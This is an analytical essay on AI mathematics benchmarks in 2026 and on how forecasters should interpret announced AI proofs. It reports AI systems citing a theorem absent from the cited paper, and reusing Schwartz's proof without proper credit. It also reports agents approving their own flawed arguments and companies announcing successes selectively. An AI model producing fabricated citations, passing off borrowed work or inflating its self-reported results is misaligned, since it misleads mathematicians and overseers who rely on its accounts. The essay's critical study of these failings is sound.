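The contributors had recorded how long each answer took them, but these times were a poor guide to which problems AI would find hard. Problem 6, on lattices built from trees, took two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. All four systems failed on Problem 4, on how maps between four-dimensional boxes stretch surfaces, though Larry Guth of MIT had proved the result in about two weeks while spending a third of his working time on it. ChatGPT's attempted proof cited a theorem from one of Guth's papers that was almost identical to the result it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

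### Borrowing in Problem 2

Even when an answer is unpublished, a system may not have to find the method for itself, as the results on Problem 2 show. Richard Schwartz of Brown University based the question on his own solution of an old problem about paper Moebius bands. A Moebius band is a strip of paper whose ends are joined after a half twist. Schwartz had proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced the smooth paper with flat triangles that change shape in certain ways, so that a system could not simply quote his theorem.

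Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who did not know it might need years. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems produced correct solutions, and all three translated his earlier proof into the new setting.

None of the three solutions credited Schwartz properly. ProofCouncil's followed his paper line by line in places and reused its labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite it. The UCLA system's cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT's cited him, but not for the half of the proof taken from him. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such work would face a plagiarism complaint. All three solutions still passed, because the rules did not allow referees to fail a correct and comprehensible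 proof for bad citations.

The scores therefore measure correctness much better than originality. Translating a difficult proof into a new setting takes skill, and ProofCouncil's construction in the second half of the problem surprised the referees. But a reader who knew only that the problem was unpublished might think the systems had done something closer to Schwartz's original work, which took him about four years, on and off.

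According to Nature, the June test was the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Tao, who calls First Proof an independent assessment, was one of the principal investigators of the UCLA entry. First Proof has also accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, although it does not use them to pay its editors. These ties could raise doubts about its independence, but other experts can check the grades because the organisers published the solutions, logs and referee reports.

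### The third batch

The organisers repeated the test in October with ten new problems, whose proofs could run to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems: GPT-6 Astra on its own, a new version of ProofCouncil, an academic harness called MerLean, Anthropic's Siege, and Humanize, which used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

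Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could score lower than no answer, which scored zero. An average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. *From Solvers to Research* reports that, by this standard, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege's total understates its reliability, because it declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right.

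Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's $1,888, compared with $117 and about $3,200 for the corresponding entries in June. ProofCouncil got two more answers right than Astra, at an extra cost of about $926 each, while Astra averaged about $5 per correct answer. Humanize's run cost about $2,000 and produced no correct answers.

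A harness does not always help. MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did with a single prompt. *ProofCouncil* (2026), its developers' report on trials with 33 other problems, describes how the system often got stuck trying to patch one gap in a proof when it needed a different approach.

Citations improved but were still poor. Referees considered them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition.

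First Proof says both leading entries improved by two problems since June, and ProofCouncil's gain seems to include the answer it lost to a technical fault. But the problems and the scoring had also changed, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches into a single success rate. Ten problems also give only a rough estimate. If a system solves nine out of ten, its true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. For seven out of ten, the range is about 35% to 93%.

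### What happens when a team grades itself

Members of the UCLA team later tested another system, Ansatz, on the same problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that it passed all ten of the June problems, while the team's official entry had passed five. They ran Ansatz in September with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the improvement may be real.

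However, the two scores measure different things. Ansatz solved eight problems within its normal time limit and a ninth after the team let it continue. The tenth pass was for a partial result on Problem 3. That allowance is reasonable, since the problem has no known complete answer and the referees had passed a partial one in June. The bigger difference is that an AI verifier, rather than outside experts, judged the proofs. The official solutions had also been public for three months. The team blocked web access, but that does not remove anything a model learned in training.

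One of the team's own experiments shows how lenient self-review can be. When the agents that wrote the arguments also reviewed them, they rejected three of 831. A separate AI verifier then examined 206 of the accepted arguments and rejected 20. As a result, the team withdrew one of the seven solutions it had claimed in that experiment. The 206 were not a random sample, so the error rate among all the accepted arguments could be higher or lower than 10%.

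Ansatz solved nine of the October problems after the team lifted the time limit for two of them. A language model graded the results by comparing what Ansatz had proved with the published answers, but it did not review the proofs. Jiang and colleagues state these limits clearly, but a headline comparing their nine with ProofCouncil's nine would leave them out.

### FrontierMath Erdős

No panel of referees could repeat this work for every new model, and an open problem has no known answer to check against. FrontierMath Erdős avoids both difficulties by requiring a proof in Lean. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model can either prove or disprove a conjecture, and Comparator, which checks for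 altered statements and hidden assumptions, must accept the proof.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

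Astra proved the conjecture in Problem 126, which is about the product of all sums of two different numbers from a set. The number of different primes that must divide that product grows faster than any fixed multiple of the logarithm of the set's size.

Astra disproved the conjecture in Problem 74, which concerns colouring the points of a network so that linked points get different colours. Suppose that two colours are enough for any n of the points after removing a limited number of links, and that this limit grows with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the limit grew. Astra showed that three colours are always enough if the limit grows slowly enough.

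Because of the budget, a third success, on Problem 1, did not count. Erdős dated this problem to 1931, and it was probably the oldest of his problems still open. The problem is to find how small the largest of n positive integers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

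OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch calculated the model's costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At Astra's actual prices, the solution to Problem 1 cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore left it out of the score, although a company announcing its own results would have had an incentive to feature it.

### The cost of a solution

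Two solutions in 68 attempts is a success rate of 2.9%. At $300 per attempt, the whole test would cost about $20,400, or roughly $10,000 per solution. The pricing mistake allows a rough check on this figure. The failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each, so the whole test probably cost about $37,000. With that larger budget, Astra found three solutions, at about $12,000 each.

These figures cover only computing. They leave out the time Bloom spent choosing problems and checking Lean statements, and the time mathematicians will need to understand the proofs.

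Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved two more conjectures, and with Problem 1 this brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Much of the extra money went on problems that Astra never solved, including 56 on which Epoch made 172 completed attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
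|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

In repeated attempts, Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 every time and never solved most of the others, so a 3% score does not mean a 3% chance on each problem. Somebody with $10,000 to spend would therefore do better to try 33 different problems once each than one problem 33 times, unless they had a particular reason to think Astra could solve that problem.

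### How much two out of 68 can tell us

Two successes in 68 attempts leave the success rate on other problems of this kind very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. If the true rate were 10%, 68 attempts would produce about seven solutions on average, and two or fewer only about 3% of the time. If it were 0.4%, two or more would be about as unlikely. The expected cost of a solution is about $3,000 at the 10% rate and about $80,000 at the 0.4% rate.

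The 68 conjectures are Bloom's favourites, not the random sample from a larger collection that the interval assumes. Seven of them concern sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new idea might solve several at once. The range is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty for other hard problems, particularly outside number theory and combinatorics.

Astra solved both problems in every attempt, so luck had little to do with its success, and a model of equal ability would very probably have solved them too. This suggests that Astra was better than the other four models. Two successes would be weak evidence of that if luck had decided which attempts worked, because one of five equally good models would have both successes about a fifth of the time.

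The score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because they have to write the proof in Lean. The AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had added to Lean's library. A model that produced the same idea on a $300 budget would probably have scored zero for it.

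The results also went out of date quickly. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The count combines different systems, budgets and numbers of attempts, so it is not equivalent to a score of 25%.

Every published solution also makes the benchmark less useful, since later models may learn it in training. Epoch plans to test each model only on problems that were still unsolved at its training cutoff. Excluding all 17 solved problems would leave 51, which would probably be harder than average. As of late October, no model Epoch had tested had a published training cutoff after June, so the full list could still be used for those models.

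### Tests that check an object instead of a proof

Two other benchmarks of open problems don't need Lean because they ask for an object that a program can test. One such object is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which three people and Claude found in August. It is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one of this order is very hard, but a computer can compare the rows in moments.

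HorizonMath has 101 problems of this type. In some, the task is to find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians have so far only approximated. The checker accepts a formula if it matches the known digits to high precision. A match makes the formula a good conjecture but doesn't prove it. A language model also has to screen out formulas that merely have the known digits written into them.

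Epoch's FrontierMath Open Problems had 50 problems when Adamczewski and Bloom described it, each with its own checking program. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their programs might not have accepted a correct solution. Epoch also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, perhaps because the object does not exist. A perfect system might therefore score as little as 60%, and nobody knows the exact maximum. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids unsolvable problems by accepting disproofs, although a conjecture that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms would still be unsolvable.

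### Solved problems and open problems

GPT-6 Astra's results vary widely with the kind of problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult problems with known answers. The model solved 70% of First Proof's October problems for less than $4 each, and 3% of Bloom's conjectures with a budget of $300 each.

First Proof's problems are useful for measuring reliability. Each has a known solution, so a system's failure can't be explained by the problem being unsolvable, and the contributors can say how much work the solution took. A mathematician who wants help with a lemma would learn more from these results than from the Erdős benchmark.

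But the systems have some information that researchers usually lack. First Proof's rules guarantee that a short proof exists, and four of the ten June problems included the exact statement to prove. Having that statement is an advantage, since on two of the other six problems Momus guessed the wrong answer and tried to prove something false.

Failure on an open problem is harder to interpret, because the problem may be beyond anyone's present methods. Solving one shows more, because the solution adds to what people know even if it contains no important new idea.

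A system can score low on such a test and still produce a long run of famous solutions. If it solves 3% of very hard problems, it would solve about 15 out of 500, enough for an announcement every week for more than three months. The public would hear about the 15 successes, while the benchmark score would also include the 485 failures. Before the test, Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. In September, Epoch AI described such breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon", which fits both that estimate and Astra's score.

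Companies also work under different conditions from those of a controlled test. They can use unreleased models, write proofs in ordinary language first, and put more resources into whichever problem looks promising. Willison estimates that the agents working on Navier–Stokes generated text that would cost $6.5 million at public prices, more than 20,000 times what Epoch allowed for one attempt.

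## How a checked claim should change a forecast

A company that announces one solved problem may have a system that solves one problem in a thousand or one in a hundred. The more likely the announcement was under the higher rate than under the lower one, the further it should move a forecaster toward the higher rate. If it was about equally likely under both, even a flawless proof should barely change the forecast.

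### One success or five

Suppose a company tries its system on 700 open problems and announces any success. If the system can solve 0.1% of such problems, the chance of at least one success is about 50% (1 − 0.999^700). If it can solve 1%, the chance is more than 99.9% (1 − 0.99^700). A tenfold higher success rate therefore makes the announcement only about twice as likely.

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies her odds by this ratio. If she gave the higher rate a 10% chance before the announcement, her odds were 1 to 9. A ratio of 2 raises them to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

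Now suppose that the company instead reports trying 700 problems and solving exactly five. At a success rate of p, the chance of this is

C(700, 5) × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁶⁹⁵

where C(700, 5) is the number of ways to choose five problems from 700. This comes to 0.07% at the lower rate and 12.8% at the higher one, a ratio of about 185 to 1. The same forecaster should go from 10% to 95%.

Small corrections to the count can change the ratio substantially. If one of the five solutions turns out to be a rediscovery, the ratio falls from 185 to about 18. If only two are confirmed as new solutions, the evidence favours the lower rate by between five and six to one. Google DeepMind's count for its run on 700 Erdős problems similarly fell from five apparently new results to four, of which two were complete solutions. A rate of 0.5% would fit either two or four successes better than 0.1% or 1% does, so in practice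 a forecaster should consider many possible rates, not just two.

Often the reader doesn't know how many problems the company tried. If the system could plausibly solve either 1% or 0.1% of the problems it tries, one or more successes in 20 attempts would favour the higher rate by about nine to one. With 5,000 attempts, the ratio would be barely above one, because even a system with the lower rate would almost certainly have solved at least one problem. No successes in 700 attempts would favour the lower rate by about 560 to one, which is far stronger evidence than the announcement of a success, but companies have little reason to publish such a result.

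These calculations treat the successes as independent. If one new idea solves five related problems, the five are worth less than the formula implies.

### Four different forecasts

A single checked proof can be excellent evidence for one forecast but poor evidence for another, because a forecaster may want to know more than the success rate.

| What to forecast | Useful evidence | Common mistake |
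|---|---|---|
| The best result a system can achieve | One checked solution to a problem on which many experts had failed | Treating that result as typical |
| The success rate on a defined set | Every success and failure on a list fixed in advance | Applying the rate to easier or harder problems |
| The cost per solution | All the money spent, divided by the number of solutions | Leaving out the failed attempts |
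| When a capability first appeared | A dated success, together with failures by earlier systems | Using the date of the announcement |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, went far beyond the best previous result achieved with AI, but FrontierMath Erdős is much better evidence on success rates and costs.

A success shows that the ability existed by the date of the solution, but the company may have had it for months without trying that problem. Failures by earlier systems are evidence that the ability didn't exist yet only if people gave those systems a fair chance, since a model that failed with a budget of $300 might have succeeded with $3,000.

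### How forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done pretty well by taking what the leaders expected within six months and predicting that it would take six to 18 months.

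In August 2025, Todd estimated that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems with known answers. He was more optimistic than most, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

He gives two reasons for the mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will see little progress for a long time and then be surprised.

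Forecasts about open problems were further off. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the million-dollar prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

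One event can't show that a 7% forecast was unreasonable, since about one in 14 such forecasts should come true. But a forecaster who gave the same event a 50% chance would deserve about seven times as much credit.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in some areas but not others. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security skills. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

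Adding a few years of progress to every AI forecast would therefore be a mistake. The forecasts that were too low are also closer to one error than to several, because the same few models raised the scores on most of these benchmarks.

### Sceptical verdicts and what followed

In her column of 22 October 2025, about the ten Erdős problems whose solutions GPT-5 had only looked up, Olson wrote that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Olson was right that Weil's announcement was misleading, but a false claim of success is not evidence that a system can't succeed. When a company withdraws a claim, a forecast about its models should return to roughly where it stood before the claim. Olson should, however, trust OpenAI's next announcement less.

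The mathematician Daniel Litt was more careful. In July 2025, after AI systems had done well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. He answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof came 16 months later, but he had allowed in the same passage that the remaining obstacles might fall soon or might already have fallen.

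In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) dates to January 2026, Litt said that the models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". By May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, Gowers was saying that he would have accepted the unit distance paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's best journals, "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. The result was certainly bigger than the small ones people had in mind in January, but whether the proof needed creativity is still debatable, since it drew heavily on known tools.

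Journalists' verdicts became outdated just as quickly. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine wrote that no single AI result was "a world-beating breakthrough", five weeks before the unit distance announcement. In June, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best system had solved six of First Proof's ten problems. In October, the best system solved nine of ten new problems.

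A mathematical result can leave a famous problem no closer to being solved and still be evidence that the AI system that produced it will soon be able to solve that problem. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* said that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. This was defensible as a statement about mathematics, because Anthropic's new bound on the zeros did not look like a step towards a full proof. But a forecaster should also have asked what the bound showed about the system's abilities.

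Most of these verdicts fairly described what AI had done when they were published, but they became bad forecasts when readers took them to describe what it would do the next year. A list of failed verdicts also doesn't show how often sceptics are wrong. Failed verdicts, like solved problems, are easy to find after the event, while few people write about the many AI predictions that sceptics correctly ignored.

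### Litt's bet

In March 2025, Litt also bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that AI would not be able to write top-quality number theory papers on its own by 2030. Besiroglu staked $250 to win $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Besiroglu would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, so presumably he thought the chance was higher and Litt thought it was lower.

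The terms appear in Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. The best models of March 2030 had to be able to produce number theory papers as good as those the *Annals* published in 2025, without detailed mathematical guidance and for no more than $100,000 in computing costs per paper. Litt would be the judge. Manifold users put the chance at 63% in both October 2025 and April 2026.

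Litt conceded in early August 2026, less than 18 months into a five-year bet. He cited the ten results OpenAI had just announced, along with other developments, but did not say that the bet's terms had been met. No AI-generated paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, and he told Be Giant that "it still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon". His concession is therefore evidence only that a well-informed sceptic changed his forecast.

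The Riemann proof in November would not have settled the bet by itself, because Alpöge guided Claude through repeated attempts. OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a better candidate. It is a number theory result that experts rate very highly, but it did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and may have cost more than the limit.

Litt's explanation of his mistake is more useful than the date he conceded. He had imagined that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models became very good at what he calls a "fairly small sliver" of mathematicians' work. He still thinks they lack many human skills, but other strengths, such as their extensive knowledge, can make up for this.

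A person who can prove a great theorem can usually also judge which questions matter and explain her work to students, so people expect the same of a model. Litt lost money partly because he expected these skills to arrive together. Someone who expects a system with one of these skills to have the rest makes the same mistake in the other direction.

### How much to update

Aaronson argues for large updates in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI systems solved the million-dollar prize problems. He objects to people who now say that of course AI can do this, and that they will reconsider when it does the next thing.

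This is a good argument against anyone who really made such a promise. If you thought in 2006 that a solution to a prize problem would be strong evidence of dangerous AI, you need a reason to think otherwise in 2026 beyond the fact that it has now happened. A good reason might be that you had assumed a machine able to solve such a problem could also do most other intellectual work, and Litt's experience suggests that this was wrong.

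After earlier results, it was reasonable to ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades. He says the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign. He adds that a week before the proof came, forecasters were still predicting it for 2035.

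Naming a single problem in advance prevents anyone from trying hundreds of problems and reporting only the one that was solved. The result could still be selected from many attempts or users, but naming the problem first makes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much stronger evidence than a solution to an equally difficult problem that nobody outside its field had heard of until the announcement.

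Public tests may also understate what the best systems can do. In First Proof's first round, people using public models solved three of the ten questions, while OpenAI and Google together solved about eight, at least partially. Scientific American suggests three possible reasons: better unreleased models, better harnesses, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google said its system had worked with "absolutely no human intervention". Only the first two reasons would justify a higher forecast of what AI can do alone.

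Audits are also slow. A forecast that treated GPT-6 Astra's September score of 3% on FrontierMath Erdős as an upper limit on what the best systems could do in October, with looser budgets, would have been far too low.

The reasons for discounting an announcement apply more to some forecasts than to others. Selection distorts the success rate but has little effect on the best result. Heavy spending matters to anyone planning to use the system, though perhaps not for long, because the cost of a single-model run at First Proof fell by more than two thirds between June and October. The number of correct answers rose from five to seven over the same period, though on different problems.

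Checkable answers are a more lasting reason for caution. If Lean can reject bad proofs automatically, a system can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. A doctor can't try a thousand treatments on one patient, and a company can't run a thousand strategies to find the best one. A system that produces one good idea in a thousand is therefore much more useful in mathematics than in work where somebody has to pick out the good idea without a reliable test.

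After a checked solution to a famous problem, forecasters should probably expect similar achievements sooner and sharply raise their estimate of the best result AI can achieve. They should change their estimate of the success rate much less until the company publishes its failures. A solution to an obscure problem should barely change any of these forecasts, unless the problem was on a list fixed in advance.

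### High-rank elliptic curves

Success on one kind of problem doesn't predict success on every other kind, even within mathematics, as the search for certain elliptic curves shows. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians look for rational points on it, where x and y are both fractions. From one such point, they can often construct infinitely many others by drawing lines through known points and reflecting. The curve's **rank** is the number of independent points they need to start with to reach essentially all the rest.

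Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves over ℚ have an upper limit, so people compete to find curves of ever higher rank. In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun raised the record from 28 to 29, the first increase in 18 years. In *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, Epoch AI asked for a curve of rank at least 30.

This was an excellent test because Epoch had stated beforehand what would count as success, and anyone can check a curve by confirming that the points lie on it and are independent. On 20 August 2026, Claude, together with Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, produced a curve of rank at least 30, and three days later one of rank at least 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used a relatively simple prompt and a version of Claude that was not publicly available. Alpöge and Howell also knew the field very well.

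Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back from Claude on 17 October with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer reported. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the 32 independent points. Claude's record had lasted 55 days, though a forecaster who had seen an 18-year gap between records end in 2024 and two further records fall in one week might have expected Claude to extend its lead quickly. In November Quanta Magazine ran an article on the race under a headline about "AI's current limits".

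The episode is only modest evidence of a limit. Anthropic may have stopped looking after rank 31, and it isn't clear whether the three mathematicians used AI. Still, the system that produced the two records did not get far ahead of the best specialists, even on a task with a clear target and results that were easy to check. Three months after Claude's last record, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which almost everyone would have considered much harder than finding the next curve.

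### Software and AI research

The best-known measure of AI progress outside mathematics is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, mostly on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time.

In mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she concluded that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

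She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed how long a person would need. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Software and mathematics both improved quickly in early 2026, as we would expect if better general-purpose models were the main cause. Unexpectedly fast progress in one is a reason to raise forecasts for the other. However, we can't convert one measure into the other. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but that doesn't give Claude a time horizon of 167 years, because nobody knows how long a person who took the right approach from the start would have needed.

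Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has tried something close to this. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes a challenge to improve the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a small language model during training. The result is a number, so a system can easily check whether a change has helped.

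Across 153 runs without human help, none of the 18 models matched the human record. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and that record, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 53.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol closed only 35.9%, although OpenAI had used the Sol Ultra version to prove the cycle double cover conjecture. The ranking is rough because the runs differed in length. Fable 5 worked for nearly nine days and Opus 5 for about three.

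These results show that an easy test alone is not enough for a model to beat the best people. They do not refute Yudkowsky, because the models did not include GPT-6 Astra and most of them made real progress. The results also show how poorly one mathematical score can predict performance in machine learning research. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, but one got more than twice as far as the other here.

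Many research tasks also require deciding what to measure, and FrontierML, a benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, includes that step. Agents get 12 hours and powerful graphics chips for each of 25 machine-learning challenges, and they design their own experiments and evaluation metrics. All five models fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*. Proving a given theorem doesn't show that a system can choose the right question, and FrontierML comes closer to testing that ability than any list of conjectures does.

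Mathematical results are best used to forecast how well AI will do work with a clear goal and a quick, reliable test, such as making a program faster or finding a flaw in a cipher. For work that depends on choosing goals, dealing with people or waiting for slow experiments, a forecaster should look for tests of that work instead. Even a real ability takes time to change the economy, and there has been no large effect on employment so far.

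### How to word a forecasting question

Forecasters can avoid many arguments by agreeing on what "AI solved an open problem" means before anyone knows the answer. Manifold's *Will Terence Tao publish a Math paper* asked whether, before 2028, Tao would publish a paper acknowledging that AI had solved "a result". The market resolved to yes more than a year before its deadline. But the wording covered anything from a routine lemma to a famous conjecture and set no limit on human help, so someone could have given the question a high probability without being optimistic about AI.

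The Manifold market *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* is more precise. It requires a publicly available, autonomous system and compares that system's chance of solving a typical conjecture with a human mathematician's chance in the same time. The doctoral student who created the market and would decide its outcome promised not to bet. But the title refers to every human, while the text refers to "a human mathematician", who could be a Fields medallist or an average professor. Also, nobody can measure the chance of solving a "typical" conjecture without a list of such conjectures.

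A better question could use the 51 problems on Bloom's list of 68 that were still unsolved on 29 October 2026:

> Will an AI system that is publicly available by 30 June 2027 solve at least three of these 51 conjectures in a single run, with one attempt at each and a budget of $300 per attempt?

The list of problems and the budget determine what a success rate would mean, and requiring a single run stops people from combining the best answers from many systems. The forecasting question still needs rules for the kinds of cases that have caused trouble.

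1. **Rediscovery.** If somebody finds that a solution was already public before the run, that conjecture doesn't count. People should have a fixed period to search, perhaps 90 days after the run. The earlier solution to Problem 333 turned up within hours, but the olympiad solution to Problem 397 took weeks.

2. **Misstatement.** The question should come with a Lean statement of every conjecture and the name of a specialist who has approved it. If a statement later turns out to be wrong, the conjecture doesn't count, whether or not the system solved it. For a problem like 741, whose answer depends on the meaning of "density", the specialist must choose the meaning in advance.

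3. **Human help.** The organisers should publish one prompt for all 51 conjectures before the run starts, and nobody should send the system anything else until it finishes. A harness is fine if it is also public and fixed in advance. Epoch marked its elliptic curve problem as solved by AI although the credit went to Claude with two experts, which suits a question about what AI can help people find. A question about autonomy would need to say whether experts may write the prompt.

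4. **Partial results.** Proving one part of a conjecture, or a special case, doesn't count. Otherwise two people could look at the same run and reach different totals, as they could for DeepMind's nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems.

5. **Dates.** The date of the run decides whether the system met the deadline, and the search and any other checks can finish later. If nobody runs the test by the end of 2027, the question should be void. Resolving it to "no" would treat a lack of testing as a failure by the system.

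The judge should have no money on the outcome and should publish her reasons. If possible, she should try the rules on a few past cases before the question opens. This is hard to do afterwards, as the Clay Mathematics Institute is now finding with prize rules that predate AI.

No single question can cover everything a forecaster wants to know. The one above would miss a system that solves half its problems at $10,000 per problem attempted, and would also miss one that a company uses privately. A forecaster who cares about the best possible result should ask separately whether any system will solve a named problem by a certain date, with no limit on spending. If cost matters more, the forecaster should ask when a run's total cost per solution, including every failure, will first fall below a stated amount.
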